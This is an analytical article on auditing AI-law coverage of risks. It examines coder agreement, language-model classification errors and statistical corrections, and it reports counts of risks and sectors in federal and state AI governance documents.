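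To test the result, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate annotator-validator pairs. They report a Guilford's g of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1 across categories, and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.83, ranging from 0.43 to 1. The two statistics are probably mislabeled. For yes-or-no categories, Guilford's g is twice the observed agreement minus one. Applying that formula to 0.914 and 0.714 gives 0.83 and 0.43, which match the reported AC1 figures. So the first set of figures looks like plain percentage agreement, and the second looks like Guilford's g, which assumes 50% chance agreement no matter how rare a category is.

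On that reading, the pairs agreed on 91.4% of cells overall, and on 15 of the 21 documents in the category with the least agreement. AGORA documents average 10.2 categories each. If the test documents were typical and both pairs applied the same number of categories, kappa would be about 0.63, and each pair would have applied about two-thirds of the categories that the other did. That is decent agreement for difficult material, but the coders in each pair had already corrected each other's mistakes, so a lone coder would probably do worse.

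Semitsu and colleagues also tested how closely human raters agree. Three AI safety researchers compared the UK institute's research agenda with each of two White House documents, scoring their similarity from 0 to 5 in each of the 15 categories. The paper describes the agreement as high, and most scores were close, but all three researchers gave the same score in only 8 of the 30 comparisons. One researcher gave nine zeros, while the other two gave three each, in the same three comparisons. A zero means the documents have almost nothing in common, so the researchers differed most consistently on the judgment closest to "covered or not covered."

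The six disputed zeros involved content authentication (twice), security, data quality, transparency, and policy and governance frameworks. For security, one pair of documents got scores of 0, 2 and 3. The researchers worked from the same activities and summaries that language models had prepared. If they had read the original documents and extracted the activities themselves, they would have had more to disagree about.

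Coders seem to find it easier to agree on whether a rule exists than on how strong it is. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), which covers Australian universities' policies on generative AI, two coders agreed on 88% of judgments about disclosure, with a kappa of 0.82. But when they sorted 75 cases into five categories, from permitted to clearly prohibited, they agreed on only 43 (57%), with a kappa of 0.40. Half of the 32 disagreements were between "potential policy breach" and "clearly prohibited," and another ten were between "indeterminate" and "permitted with conditions." An auditor will probably have similar trouble distinguishing a brief mention from good coverage.

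Narrower questions help coders agree. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two researchers answered the same four questions, based on a data protection law, about the privacy policies of 91 websites. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 for every question. Coders can learn what to look for from a data protection law, but they have to interpret much more when they apply a category such as "governance failure".

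Reported agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, report 84% to 95% agreement between a model and human experts, but they count a match when the two share at least one label, even if a policy has several.

### Ranking the least covered risks

In the federal study, no document mentions AI welfare. Only three other risk subdomains appear in fewer than 36 documents, and the next five appear in 36 to 41 each. A language model produced these scores. How far might the counts move if a second coder disagreed with it about as often as people disagree with each other?

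Suppose two coders each mark *n* documents for a risk, and a share *a* of each coder's documents is also marked by the other. Then *a* × *n* documents are marked by both coders, and (2 − *a*) × *n* by at least one. The table shows this range when *a* is two-thirds, as estimated from AGORA's test, and when it is 40%, as in the kappa example.

| Risk | Reported count | Range if coders confirm two-thirds | Range if coders confirm 40% |
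|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 6–12 | 4–14 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 11–21 | 6–26 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 14–28 | 8–34 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 24–48 | 14–58 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 25–51 | 15–61 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 221–443 | 133–531 |

Even at 40% agreement, all five rare risks stay well below security flaws, so the broad finding holds. Their order is less certain. At two-thirds agreement, multi-agent risks are still below power centralization, but their range overlaps with that of the devaluation of human effort. At 40%, the order of the five could change almost completely. An auditor could reasonably report that these five risks are rarely mentioned, but should not put much weight on which one came second or third from the bottom.

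The rule for settling disagreements determines where in the range the final count falls. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three people code 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. When discussion didn't settle a cell, they chose the more conservative code, for example changing "affirmatively covered" to "silent." This protects buyers who might otherwise assume an insurer would pay. The same rule would make the gaps look larger in a gap analysis. Leung and colleagues describe their process but give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how many cells the rule affected.

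Later calculations are especially sensitive to a single document when a risk has a count of zero. For each risk, Hung and colleagues took the documents that mention it and calculated the share that also mention a given sector, such as finance. AI welfare had a count of zero, so one document on it would raise that share from zero to 100% for every sector the document mentioned. They therefore repeated their sector comparison without AI welfare.

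These ranges don't include documents that both coders miss, and people do miss rare items. *Gen AI TAR*, a trade press article on legal document review, describes an expert who marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant. After seeing an AI system's reasons for disagreeing with some of his decisions, he changed ten from "not relevant" to "relevant." Those reasons may have persuaded him to make some wrong changes, but if all ten were right, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents.

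An auditor can check for missed documents by rereading a sample of the blanks. For multi-agent risks, 675 federal documents are blank. If the auditor reread 100 of them at random and found no mention of the risk, as many as 18 missed documents could still remain, at 95% confidence, which would be enough to triple the count. The counts for multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort differ by seven documents, and ruling out that many missed documents would take rereading about 235 blanks. It would be quicker to start with the documents most likely to contain a missed mention, such as those that discuss AI agents or automated trading, and then sample from the rest.

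## Language models as coders

The matrix in the federal study has 16,416 scores, one for each of 24 risks in each of 684 documents. Few teams can pay two people to read that much law, so several recent audits use a language model as the coder. The savings can be large. Cole and colleagues spent €446.84 on all their experiments with policy texts from six countries. But a model that misapplies a category can repeat the mistake hundreds of times, whereas mistakes by several human coders partly cancel out.

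### The MIT and Georgetown governance map

Hung and colleagues took their scores from a map of the AGORA archive that researchers at MIT built with CSET. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., 2025) introduced the map in October 2025. The team began with a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents from several US jurisdictions. They looked at cost, reliability between coders, and whether people and models broadly agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, performed best, and the team used it to classify more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 covered more than 1,000 documents and added classifications for legislative status, stages of the AI lifecycle and the types of system that each document covers (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

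In their accounts of the pilot, CSET and Hung et al. both name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model that agreed most with the human reviewers, but neither gives a figure for that agreement. So readers can't tell whether the model came close to the reviewers or was only closer than the other four models.

Even if the model had scored a risk correctly in all six pilot documents, its true error rate on that risk could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The pilot provided even less evidence about rare risks, because six documents drawn at random from the federal study would have about an 8% chance of including any of the nine that mention multi-agent risks. A pilot of this size can help a team choose between models, but it can't show how often the chosen model is wrong.

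In the April update, the team replaced a five-point scoring scale with the three-point scale that Hung and colleagues use, and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven. A shorter scale tends to raise agreement because it gives coders fewer ways to disagree. Two coders who would have chosen 4 and 5 on the old scale might both choose "good coverage" on the new one, even if neither reads the document any better. The change also does little to improve the measurement of breadth if the team merged only the levels above "no coverage."

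### Finding "governance failure" in governance documents

The model's best-known error involves the governance failure category. Almost every document in an AI governance archive describes governance arrangements, such as a new office or a required risk management program, but a coder should mark this category only if the document explains how those arrangements might fail.

The model does not apply this distinction reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model does not identify governance failure well enough to support the finding that it is among the most covered risks. The initiative's current summary of the results still ranks governance failure second, but warns more generally that the model finds too much coverage when a document contains governance-related language. The newsletter summary gives "risk management" as an example of a phrase that triggers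 this error.

This error can hide a gap. An auditor who compares the map with a standard of need will probably conclude that governance failure is well covered, even though legislators may rarely discuss how oversight could fail. Hung and colleagues list governance among the risks that get the most attention, so their study has the same problem.

The model can make the opposite error with sectors of the economy. learnbydoingwithsteven reports that accurate classification depends heavily on explicit sector terms. A rule about algorithms that approve loans might therefore not be counted as covering finance if it never names the sector. Hung and colleagues find the largest gaps in finance and health care, and missed documents would make those gaps look larger than they are.

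The MIT team uses spot-checks to find mistakes and improve the tool while its systematic validation continues. Spot-checks can find problems such as the one with governance failure, but they can't give an error rate unless reviewers choose documents at random and check both those the tool flagged and those it didn't.

### Adding human review

Saeri and colleagues gave people a much larger role in their study of 200 companies. They searched company documents for 165 terms related to AI and its risks, which produced 7,085 passages. For each passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first decided whether the company acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, then identified which of the 24 risks in the MIT repository it acknowledged. The model had to quote the passage as evidence for each risk.

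A 2024 document from Intel warns that language models can amplify biases in society and that people can manipulate them into writing phishing emails. GPT-5.2 put the sentence about bias under discrimination and the one about phishing under fraud. A reviewer can check each label in seconds by reading the quotation next to it.

To validate the labels, human coders independently classified a random sample of 500 passages. A passage can have several labels in the second stage, so Saeri and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one chose. If a person marks discrimination and privacy, and the model marks those two plus fraud, the similarity is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

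| Stage | Measure | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Which risks does it acknowledge? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

Agreement between the model and the human coders was at least as high as agreement among the human coders. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a person. If one coder is strict and another is lenient, a model whose judgments fall between theirs will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

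The figures also combine all 24 risks. Companies almost never acknowledged some of these, so a sample of 500 passages probably contains few examples of them, and the second-stage scores mostly reflect common risks such as discrimination.

Saeri and colleagues had a person review the evidence for all 4,800 combinations of company and risk, rather than relying on the model for the final result. The reviewer used the model's labels and quotations, the passages and the original documents. This should remove most false positives (cases where the model labels a risk that is not there). It is less effective against omissions, because the reviewer starts from the model's labels and has little reason to reread a passage the model left unlabeled.

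### Results for individual labels

Agreement pooled across labels can be high even if the model fails completely on one of them. Jaworski and Sutton therefore report results for each label in their study, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify passages from UK annual reports. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases the model flags. Recall divided by precision is the number of passages the model flags for each true case.

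| Label | True passages (of 474) | Precision | Recall | Passages flagged per true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| Use of an outside AI vendor | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Adoption of AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Harm caused by AI | 0 | 0 | undefined | 40 flags, all false |

The model missed very little, but it labeled 40 passages, or 8% of the sample, as describing a harm that AI had caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. Jaworski and Sutton therefore read every passage with that label in the full collection. Without that check, they could have reported many harms that never happened.

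The errors for the other labels have less effect on the headline figures, which count reports. A wrongly flagged passage doesn't change the count if another passage in the same report does discuss AI risk. The true error rates could be somewhat higher than those in the table. One person labeled the passages and then reviewed every disagreement with the model, sometimes deciding that the model was right. Nobody reviewed the cases where the two agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain.

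Like the human coders in other studies, the model did better at recognizing a risk than at categorizing it. Its mean Jaccard similarity with the human labels was 0.73 for the broad labels, but only 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the difference to the model assigning more labels than the annotator did, many of them valid.

Cole and colleagues' model, GPT-4o, did the same. It assigned 2,336 labels for policy instruments, such as grants or tax relief, while the human respondents assigned 1,281, so at most 55% of its labels could have matched a human one. The study still reports high agreement because it requires only one shared label, and extra labels don't lower the figure. Some of the extra labels may be correct, since a busy official filling in a survey might list only a policy's main features. But a model that adds labels freely will make almost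 every topic look better covered.

Cole and colleagues also tested the labels by training other models to reproduce them. The best scored 98 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. This shows that GPT-4o labeled the texts consistently, but the labels could still be wrong, since a second model can learn the first one's mistakes. They found that GPT-4o's labels matched people's more closely when the label was clearly defined, such as tax relief for research, than when it was broad, such as "public research debates."

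### Changing the model or the prompt

An auditor who switches models may get different results from the same documents. Semitsu and colleagues had five models score the similarity of AI safety documents from 0 to 5 in 15 categories, using identical prompts and settings. On the two pairs of documents that people also scored, the models' scores differed from the human scores by 1 to 2 points on average. This average difference varied by 0.43 to 0.70 points across models for a given human rater, but by only about 0.3 points across raters for a given model.

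So the choice of model mattered more than the choice of human rater. The five models and the human raters all started from the same extracted activities, and the results might have varied even more if the models had not.

The size of the difference is harder to apply to gap analyses because the scores measure how similar two documents are, not whether they cover a risk. The prompts also had no worked examples or detailed rubric. Stronger models with better instructions might come closer to the human scores.

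Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote. This helps when the models make different mistakes. It would not correct errors in coding for governance failure if most of the models treated "risk management" as a sign of that risk.

The effect of the prompt is less clear, because Semitsu and colleagues kept it fixed. The MIT team changed its prompts, but it also changed the scale and added documents, so comparing its results before and after can't isolate the prompt's effect. The comparison does roughly test whether the findings hold after a revision. Governance failure fell from the most covered risk to the second most covered, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort remained the three least covered. The low counts for those three are therefore less likely to come from one version of the prompt, but they would also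 be stable if the model overlooked the same passages both times.

### Why false positives matter most for rare risks

A coder with a low error rate can still badly overstate the coverage of a rare risk. Suppose that 1% of documents truly cover a risk. The coder catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. In a corpus of 1,000 documents:

- 10 documents cover the risk, and the coder flags 9 of them.
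- 990 documents do not cover it, and the coder flags about 30 of them.
- The coder flags about 39 documents in total, so measured coverage is 3.9%.

Measured coverage is almost four times the true figure, and about three-quarters of the flags are wrong, even though the coder classified 97% of the documents correctly. The next table applies the same error rates to other levels of coverage.

| True coverage | Measured coverage | Share of flags that are correct |
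|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 88% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |

The coder overstates coverage of risks that few documents address and slightly understates coverage of common ones, so differences in coverage look smaller than they are. A risk that no document covers scores 3%, which an auditor could mistake for a small amount of attention.

The model's error rate differs by risk. It flagged multi-agent risks in nine of the 684 federal documents, or 1.3%, and AI welfare in none. Even if all nine flags were wrong, its false-positive rate for either risk would be no higher than 1.3%, well below 3%. For governance failure, the rate is probably much higher than 3%. An average error rate for all 24 risks would be misleading for any of these three.

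False positives for a rare risk are also quick to remove. One person could read the nine documents on multi-agent risks in a few days and reject any that don't belong. Searching the blanks for missed documents would take much longer.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows the coder's error rates can work backward from measured coverage to true coverage. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

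true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0387 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), which gives the correct answer of 1%.

The formula works poorly for rare risks unless the auditor knows the false-positive rate precisely. If the rate is 3% but the auditor assumes 2%, the corrected figure is 2.1%, twice the true coverage. If the auditor assumes 4%, the corrected figure is negative. Suppose the auditor estimates the rate from 300 documents that do not cover the risk, and the coder wrongly flags nine of them. The estimate is 3%, but the 95% range runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, so true coverage could be anything from zero to 2.6%.

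Recall is even harder to estimate because it requires true examples. At 1% coverage, the auditor would have to read about 5,000 documents to find 50 of them. The formula also assumes that the coder has the same error rates on the test documents and the corpus, but rates measured on short executive orders may not hold for long spending bills. The formula corrects only the total, so the auditor still doesn't know which flags are wrong.

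Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the error rates separately. The auditor hand-codes a random sample and measures how far the model's total is off in that sample:

corrected share = model's share in the corpus + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 3.9% of 1,000 documents. In a random sample of 200, it flags eight and a person finds that only two cover the risk. The model's estimate is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 3.9% gives a corrected share of 0.9%.

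This method greatly narrows the margin of error for common risks but can widen it for rare ones. The table compares the 95% margins of error from the 200 hand-coded documents alone with those from combining the documents with the model's scores, assuming the same coder as before.

| True coverage | Hand-coded sample alone | Sample combined with model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.9 points | ±3.5 points |
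| 1% | ±1.4 points | ±2.4 points |

At 50% coverage, using the model's scores halves the margin of error, which would otherwise take four times as much hand-coding. At 1% coverage, the model's false positives add more noise than information. Later versions of the method give the model less weight in such cases. This avoids the loss of precision, but the resulting estimate is little better than one from the hand-coded sample alone.

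For rare risks, the auditor can do better by sampling some documents more heavily than others. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows this as long as every document has a known chance of selection. The method then weights each correction by the inverse of that chance. The auditor can also use the corrected labels in later analysis, such as a test of whether newer bills are more likely to cover a risk.

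In the example, the auditor could read 239 documents, made up of all 39 flagged documents and a random 200 of the 961 others. Nine of the flagged documents would cover the risk. Each missed document found in the sample would represent about five in the corpus, because the sample includes about one in five of the unflagged documents. If the sample contained none, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most 12 missed documents remained in the corpus, which would put true coverage between 0.9% and 2.1%.

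These corrections assume the human codes are correct. Saeri and colleagues' human coders had kappas as low as 0.43 on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, so a different reader could produce a different corrected figure. It is therefore worth having two people code the sample and settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the correction. For governance failure, they would first have to agree on what counts as describing a failure.

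## What audits of laws and government documents have found

Several of the largest audits of AI law take their documents from AGORA, Georgetown's archive, so their results depend on which documents Georgetown includes and how it divides them.

### What AGORA contains

AGORA excludes general laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though that act can apply to an employer with a biased hiring algorithm. Arnold and colleagues explain that AGORA would include a federal regulation on how the act applies to discriminatory AI. A text doesn't have to use the words "artificial intelligence," so rules on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify, but screeners reject texts that mention AI only in passing.

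According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA, the archive this Georgetown group runs, is meant to include every relevant federal law and regulation since 2020, whether enacted or only proposed, and every executive order. Staff collect state and foreign texts ad hoc. Of the 168 documents fully annotated by July 2024, 140 were federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. AGORA's count of federal documents is therefore close to complete, but its counts for California or China could be badly off.

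Many of these documents have no legal force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to pick out AGORA's "hard law," meaning texts that create enforceable obligations or would if they passed. Of these, 43% are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are pending proposals.

AGORA also affects the counts by splitting up large laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* lists 37 AI sections from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. An audit that counts documents therefore gives that one act 37 times the weight of a law that AGORA keeps whole.

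The 77 categories that Georgetown's annotators apply, called tags, fall into five groups:

- **Risk factors** are features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security.
- **Harms** are the consequences that a text tries to prevent, such as injury or financial loss.
- **Governance strategies** are the means a text uses, such as requiring an evaluation or creating an institution.
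- **Incentives** are rewards or penalties for complying, such as subsidies and fines.
- **Application domains** are the parts of the economy or government where people use the AI.

MIT's subdomains mix the first two groups. They include security flaws, which are a feature of a system, alongside inequality and environmental harm, which are consequences. Georgetown's tags can therefore separate laws about how AI systems work from laws aimed at a particular consequence, which the MIT scores cannot do.

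### What Congress enacted from 2020 to 2025

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* applies these tags to the 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual defense authorization acts and 36 come from 19 other laws, so the whole set comes from about two dozen laws.

The Emerging Technology Observatory found that about twice as many of the documents address a risk factor as address a harm. Security is the most common risk factor, followed by reliability and then safety. The most common harms are damage to health or safety, violations of rights or liberties, and damage to infrastructure.

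The most common governance strategies are government studies, evaluations, support for research or training, meetings of interested parties, and drafting further governance documents. Very few documents set performance requirements for AI systems, create new institutions, or offer incentives for compliance.

The analysts also found that fewer documents mention a risk or harm than propose a strategy, and they suggest that Congress may be more interested in harnessing AI than in addressing its downsides. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Almost any provision that does something will use one of the strategies, since even an order to write a report counts as a government study, and a provision can easily use a strategy without naming a risk.

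The shortage of performance requirements is better evidence, because Congress could have imposed them and mostly didn't.

Some of the tagged provisions have little to do with protecting the public from AI. Section 1515 of the 2025 defense act requires the Defense Department to evaluate cybersecurity products for its mobile devices. Annotators tagged it as governing security, although the passage the Observatory quotes doesn't mention AI. Other documents have the safety tag because they are meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS. Security and safety are therefore prominent in these results in large part because of the defense acts, which Congress passes every year and which contain most of its AI provisions.

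### Risks in 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues examined a wider set of federal documents, including regulations, executive orders, agency guidance and unsuccessful bills. Each document's last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The table gives their results for 22 of MIT's 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
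|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 (39%) | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 | 44% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 33% |
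| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 | 27% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12%) | 32 | 38% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 | 29% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 (9%) | 16 | 25% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 41 (6%) | 12 | 29% |
| Toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 26% |
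| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralization | 21 (3%) | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The table omits two categories, "fraud" and "cyberattacks and weapons", because the study's appendix pairs each name with the other's definition, which leaves it unclear which count belongs to which. MIT's numbering puts cyberattacks and weapons before fraud. The definitions in the appendix follow that order but the names reverse it, which suggests that the names are the mistake. But the reversed names also appear in the main text, so neither figure is reliable enough to cite until the researchers correct the error.

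Attention is concentrated on a few risks. The average document mentions about four of the 24, and the four most-mentioned risks account for 42% of all mentions. These totals include the two mislabeled categories, since swapping their labels doesn't change the sums. Only about 30% of mentions come with detailed measures, and every risk gets detailed treatment in fewer than half of the documents that mention it.

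Four social and environmental risks score low on both measures: environmental harm, inequality and worse jobs, power centralization, and the devaluation of human effort. Together they have only ten detailed treatments, compared with about 34 if they had the average depth. At most ten of the 684 documents therefore set out clear steps against any of them.

The documents rarely mention toxic content, but they cover it in more depth than any other risk. Perhaps legislators address it in dedicated bills and seldom bring it up elsewhere. Its low breadth score therefore means something different from that of environmental harm, which is also rarely mentioned but gets little detail.

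Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators write more about risks that fit established kinds of regulation, such as privacy and computer security. Social risks may get less attention because they involve disputes about who should gain or lose, and often no one is clearly responsible for them. Multi-agent risks may get less because they are new and technically difficult. These explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested with the counts, and the defense acts are a simpler explanation for at least some of the attention to security.

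Two of the top four results need caution. The model's tendency to overcount governance failure makes 267 an unreliable figure.

Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem. MIT's definition covers races that lead developers or governments to release unsafe systems. A bill that aims to keep the United States ahead of China presents competition as a goal, and a model could misclassify this as a mention of the risk. The low depth score fits that explanation, since only 41 of the 251 documents describe measures. But the score could also be low because Congress worries about unsafe races and has few ideas for preventing them. Someone would have to read a sample of the 251 documents to determine which explanation is right.

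### How the federal results compare with the whole archive

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports similar results for all of the roughly 1,000 documents in its map. Security flaws are again the most covered risk, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

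This agreement is weak corroboration, because Hung and colleagues took their scores from the same map, and the documents they studied make up about two-thirds of it. Any mistake the model made in scoring the federal documents affects both sets of results.

Competitive dynamics ranks fourth in the federal study but isn't among the top five in the full map. Transparency is in that top five, although 88 fewer federal documents mention it than mention competitive dynamics. The full map has only about 300 other documents, which include state, foreign and corporate texts. If the scores are the same in both, at least 88 more of these must mention transparency than mention competitive dynamics. The concern with competition therefore seems to come mostly from federal documents.

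### Coverage of different sectors

The same model scored how far each document covers 14 sectors of the economy and government. The table shows eight of them.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 269 | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 (57%) | 161 | 41% |
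| Information | 310 (45%) | 139 | 45% |
| Education | 220 (32%) | 52 | 24% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 36 | 39% |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 (5%) | 2 | 6% |

Hung and colleagues describe finance and health care as thinly covered, meaning relative to how vulnerable experts consider these sectors. Health care ranks seventh of the 14 sectors by number of mentions, and finance ranks tenth. When documents mention either sector, they cover it in detail about as often as they do scientific services, so the thin coverage comes mainly from a lack of mentions.

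These depth figures aren't comparable with those for risks, because a document can get the top score for a sector with several sentences on controls or obligations, whereas a risk typically needs at least a paragraph with clear procedures. The high depth for public administration is also unsurprising, since federal documents often give instructions to federal agencies and so describe obligations in that sector.

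The defense acts raise the figures for national security, but they don't account for its lead over finance. Through fiscal year 2026, six of these acts supplied 148 enacted documents to AGORA. Even if all 148 are in the federal study and mention national security, removing them would leave national security in 267 of the other 536 documents (50%) and finance in at most 93 (17%).

The study's example about fraud is less certain. Hung and colleagues report that only 20% of documents on fraud mention finance, even though experts rate the sector as extremely vulnerable to fraud. If the category names are swapped, that 20% refers to documents on cyberattacks and weapons, and it would be much less surprising for a law about military weapons to leave out banks.

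### Counting only enacted documents

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their study mainly measures attention, because it counts bills and laws alike. It also gives every document equal weight. A section of a flood bill that sets up a research fellowship in hydrology, with AI as a possible research priority, counts as much as an executive order on AI across the whole government.

Documents like this also lower the breadth of every risk. A fellowship program has little reason to discuss fraud or unemployment, but it still counts toward the total number of documents. The figures for security flaws (49%) and inequality (5%) would both be higher in a corpus limited to documents that regulate AI. The ranking would probably change less than the percentages.

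A count of enacted documents alone would be more useful to someone who wants to know what the law requires. The study doesn't give one, and the published totals don't allow an exact recount. They do limit how common the rarest risks could be. If 43% of the federal documents are enacted, the same share as for hard law in the whole archive, there are about 294 of them. Even if every document that mentions the risk were enacted, the results could be no higher than these:

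| Risk | Documents that mention it | Highest possible share of 294 enacted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 21 | 7% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% |

The federal share could be lower than 43%, but all four risks would still be rare in enacted texts. Even if only 200 documents were enacted, the maximum for power centralization would be just over 10%.

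The totals don't usefully limit the counts for common risks, since anywhere from none to all of the 294 enacted documents could mention security flaws. In Georgetown's analysis, security and reliability are also the most common risk factors in the 147 documents that Congress enacted. That analysis uses different categories and human annotators, so it supports the top of the ranking better than the MIT map does, although it has the same bias toward defense.

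An exact recount would need no new coding. The *AGORA Dataset* (2026), open data from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists each document's status, and MIT's online charts can already divide MIT's scores by legislative status. An auditor could also combine the sections of each defense act and check whether the ranking changes.

### What state legislatures are doing

The federal study leaves out state law, though state legislators have introduced far more AI bills than members of Congress have. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, found 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. New York had the most, with 176.

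The study used software to group the bills by theme and did not compare them with a catalog of risks. About 30% of the bills focus on setting up task forces. Such a bill could list a dozen risks for the task force to study and be counted as mentioning all of them, without restricting any use of AI.

Pham and colleagues also compared the wording of different bills and found that several resemble model bills written by outside organizations, such as the software company Workday and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. When legislators copy a model bill, an audit counts its list of risks once for each copy. The copies are real proposals but not independent judgments about which risks matter.

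An auditor scoring these bills against a risk catalog would have to collect some of the text again. To keep their analysis focused, Pham and colleagues cut every bill longer than 5,000 words to the passages around AI keywords. This left an average of 23% of the text, so a safeguard elsewhere in the bill would be lost. They also dropped about 89 budget bills because these cover so many subjects, whereas AGORA keeps the AI sections of such laws.

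The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) gives counts by theme for bills that legislators introduced in 2025:

| Theme | Bills |
|---|---|
| Public-sector governance | 223 |
| Consumer protection | 113 |
| Transparency and labeling | 91 |
| Child safety | 72 |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 |

AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* reports that more than half of the year's AI bills fall under these five themes. It describes a common strategy in which states govern their own use of AI and then regulate harms that are easy to see and enforce against. Hung and colleagues explain the federal results similarly.

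The themes don't correspond neatly to risks. Some describe whom a bill regulates ("public-sector governance") or protects ("child safety"). A child safety bill might deal with toxic content, emotional dependence on chatbots or sexual deepfakes, which belong to three different MIT subdomains. These counts therefore can't show whether the bills fill gaps in the federal matrix, though some might.

Auditors should separate state bills from laws, because counting every proposal would make companies look more heavily regulated than they are. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) reports that states enacted only about 9% of the 2025 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked. Most of the enacted bills concerned government use of AI or state investment and did not impose direct obligations on industry. Broad rules for high-risk automated decisions had more trouble passing.

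State laws enacted in 2026 focus more on child safety, data centers and consumer protection than earlier ones did, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The article attributes part of this shift to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which listed child safety and data center infrastructure among the areas where the federal government should not override state law. Some of the data center laws may address environmental harm, which only two federal documents treat in detail. An auditor would have to check whether these laws limit energy use or deal with something else, such as tax breaks.

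Human review of state bills is still at an early stage. Brown University (2026) launched a public portal in March 2026 with evaluations of about 100 state and federal bills. The team hopes to cover enough bills to identify larger trends.

### The European Union and other jurisdictions

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares 21 laws, declarations and company policies from several jurisdictions, chosen for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most capable AI models. It scores each one from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. The average score is 0.64, which is below the score of 1 given to an instrument that refers to a risk but provides no measures against it.

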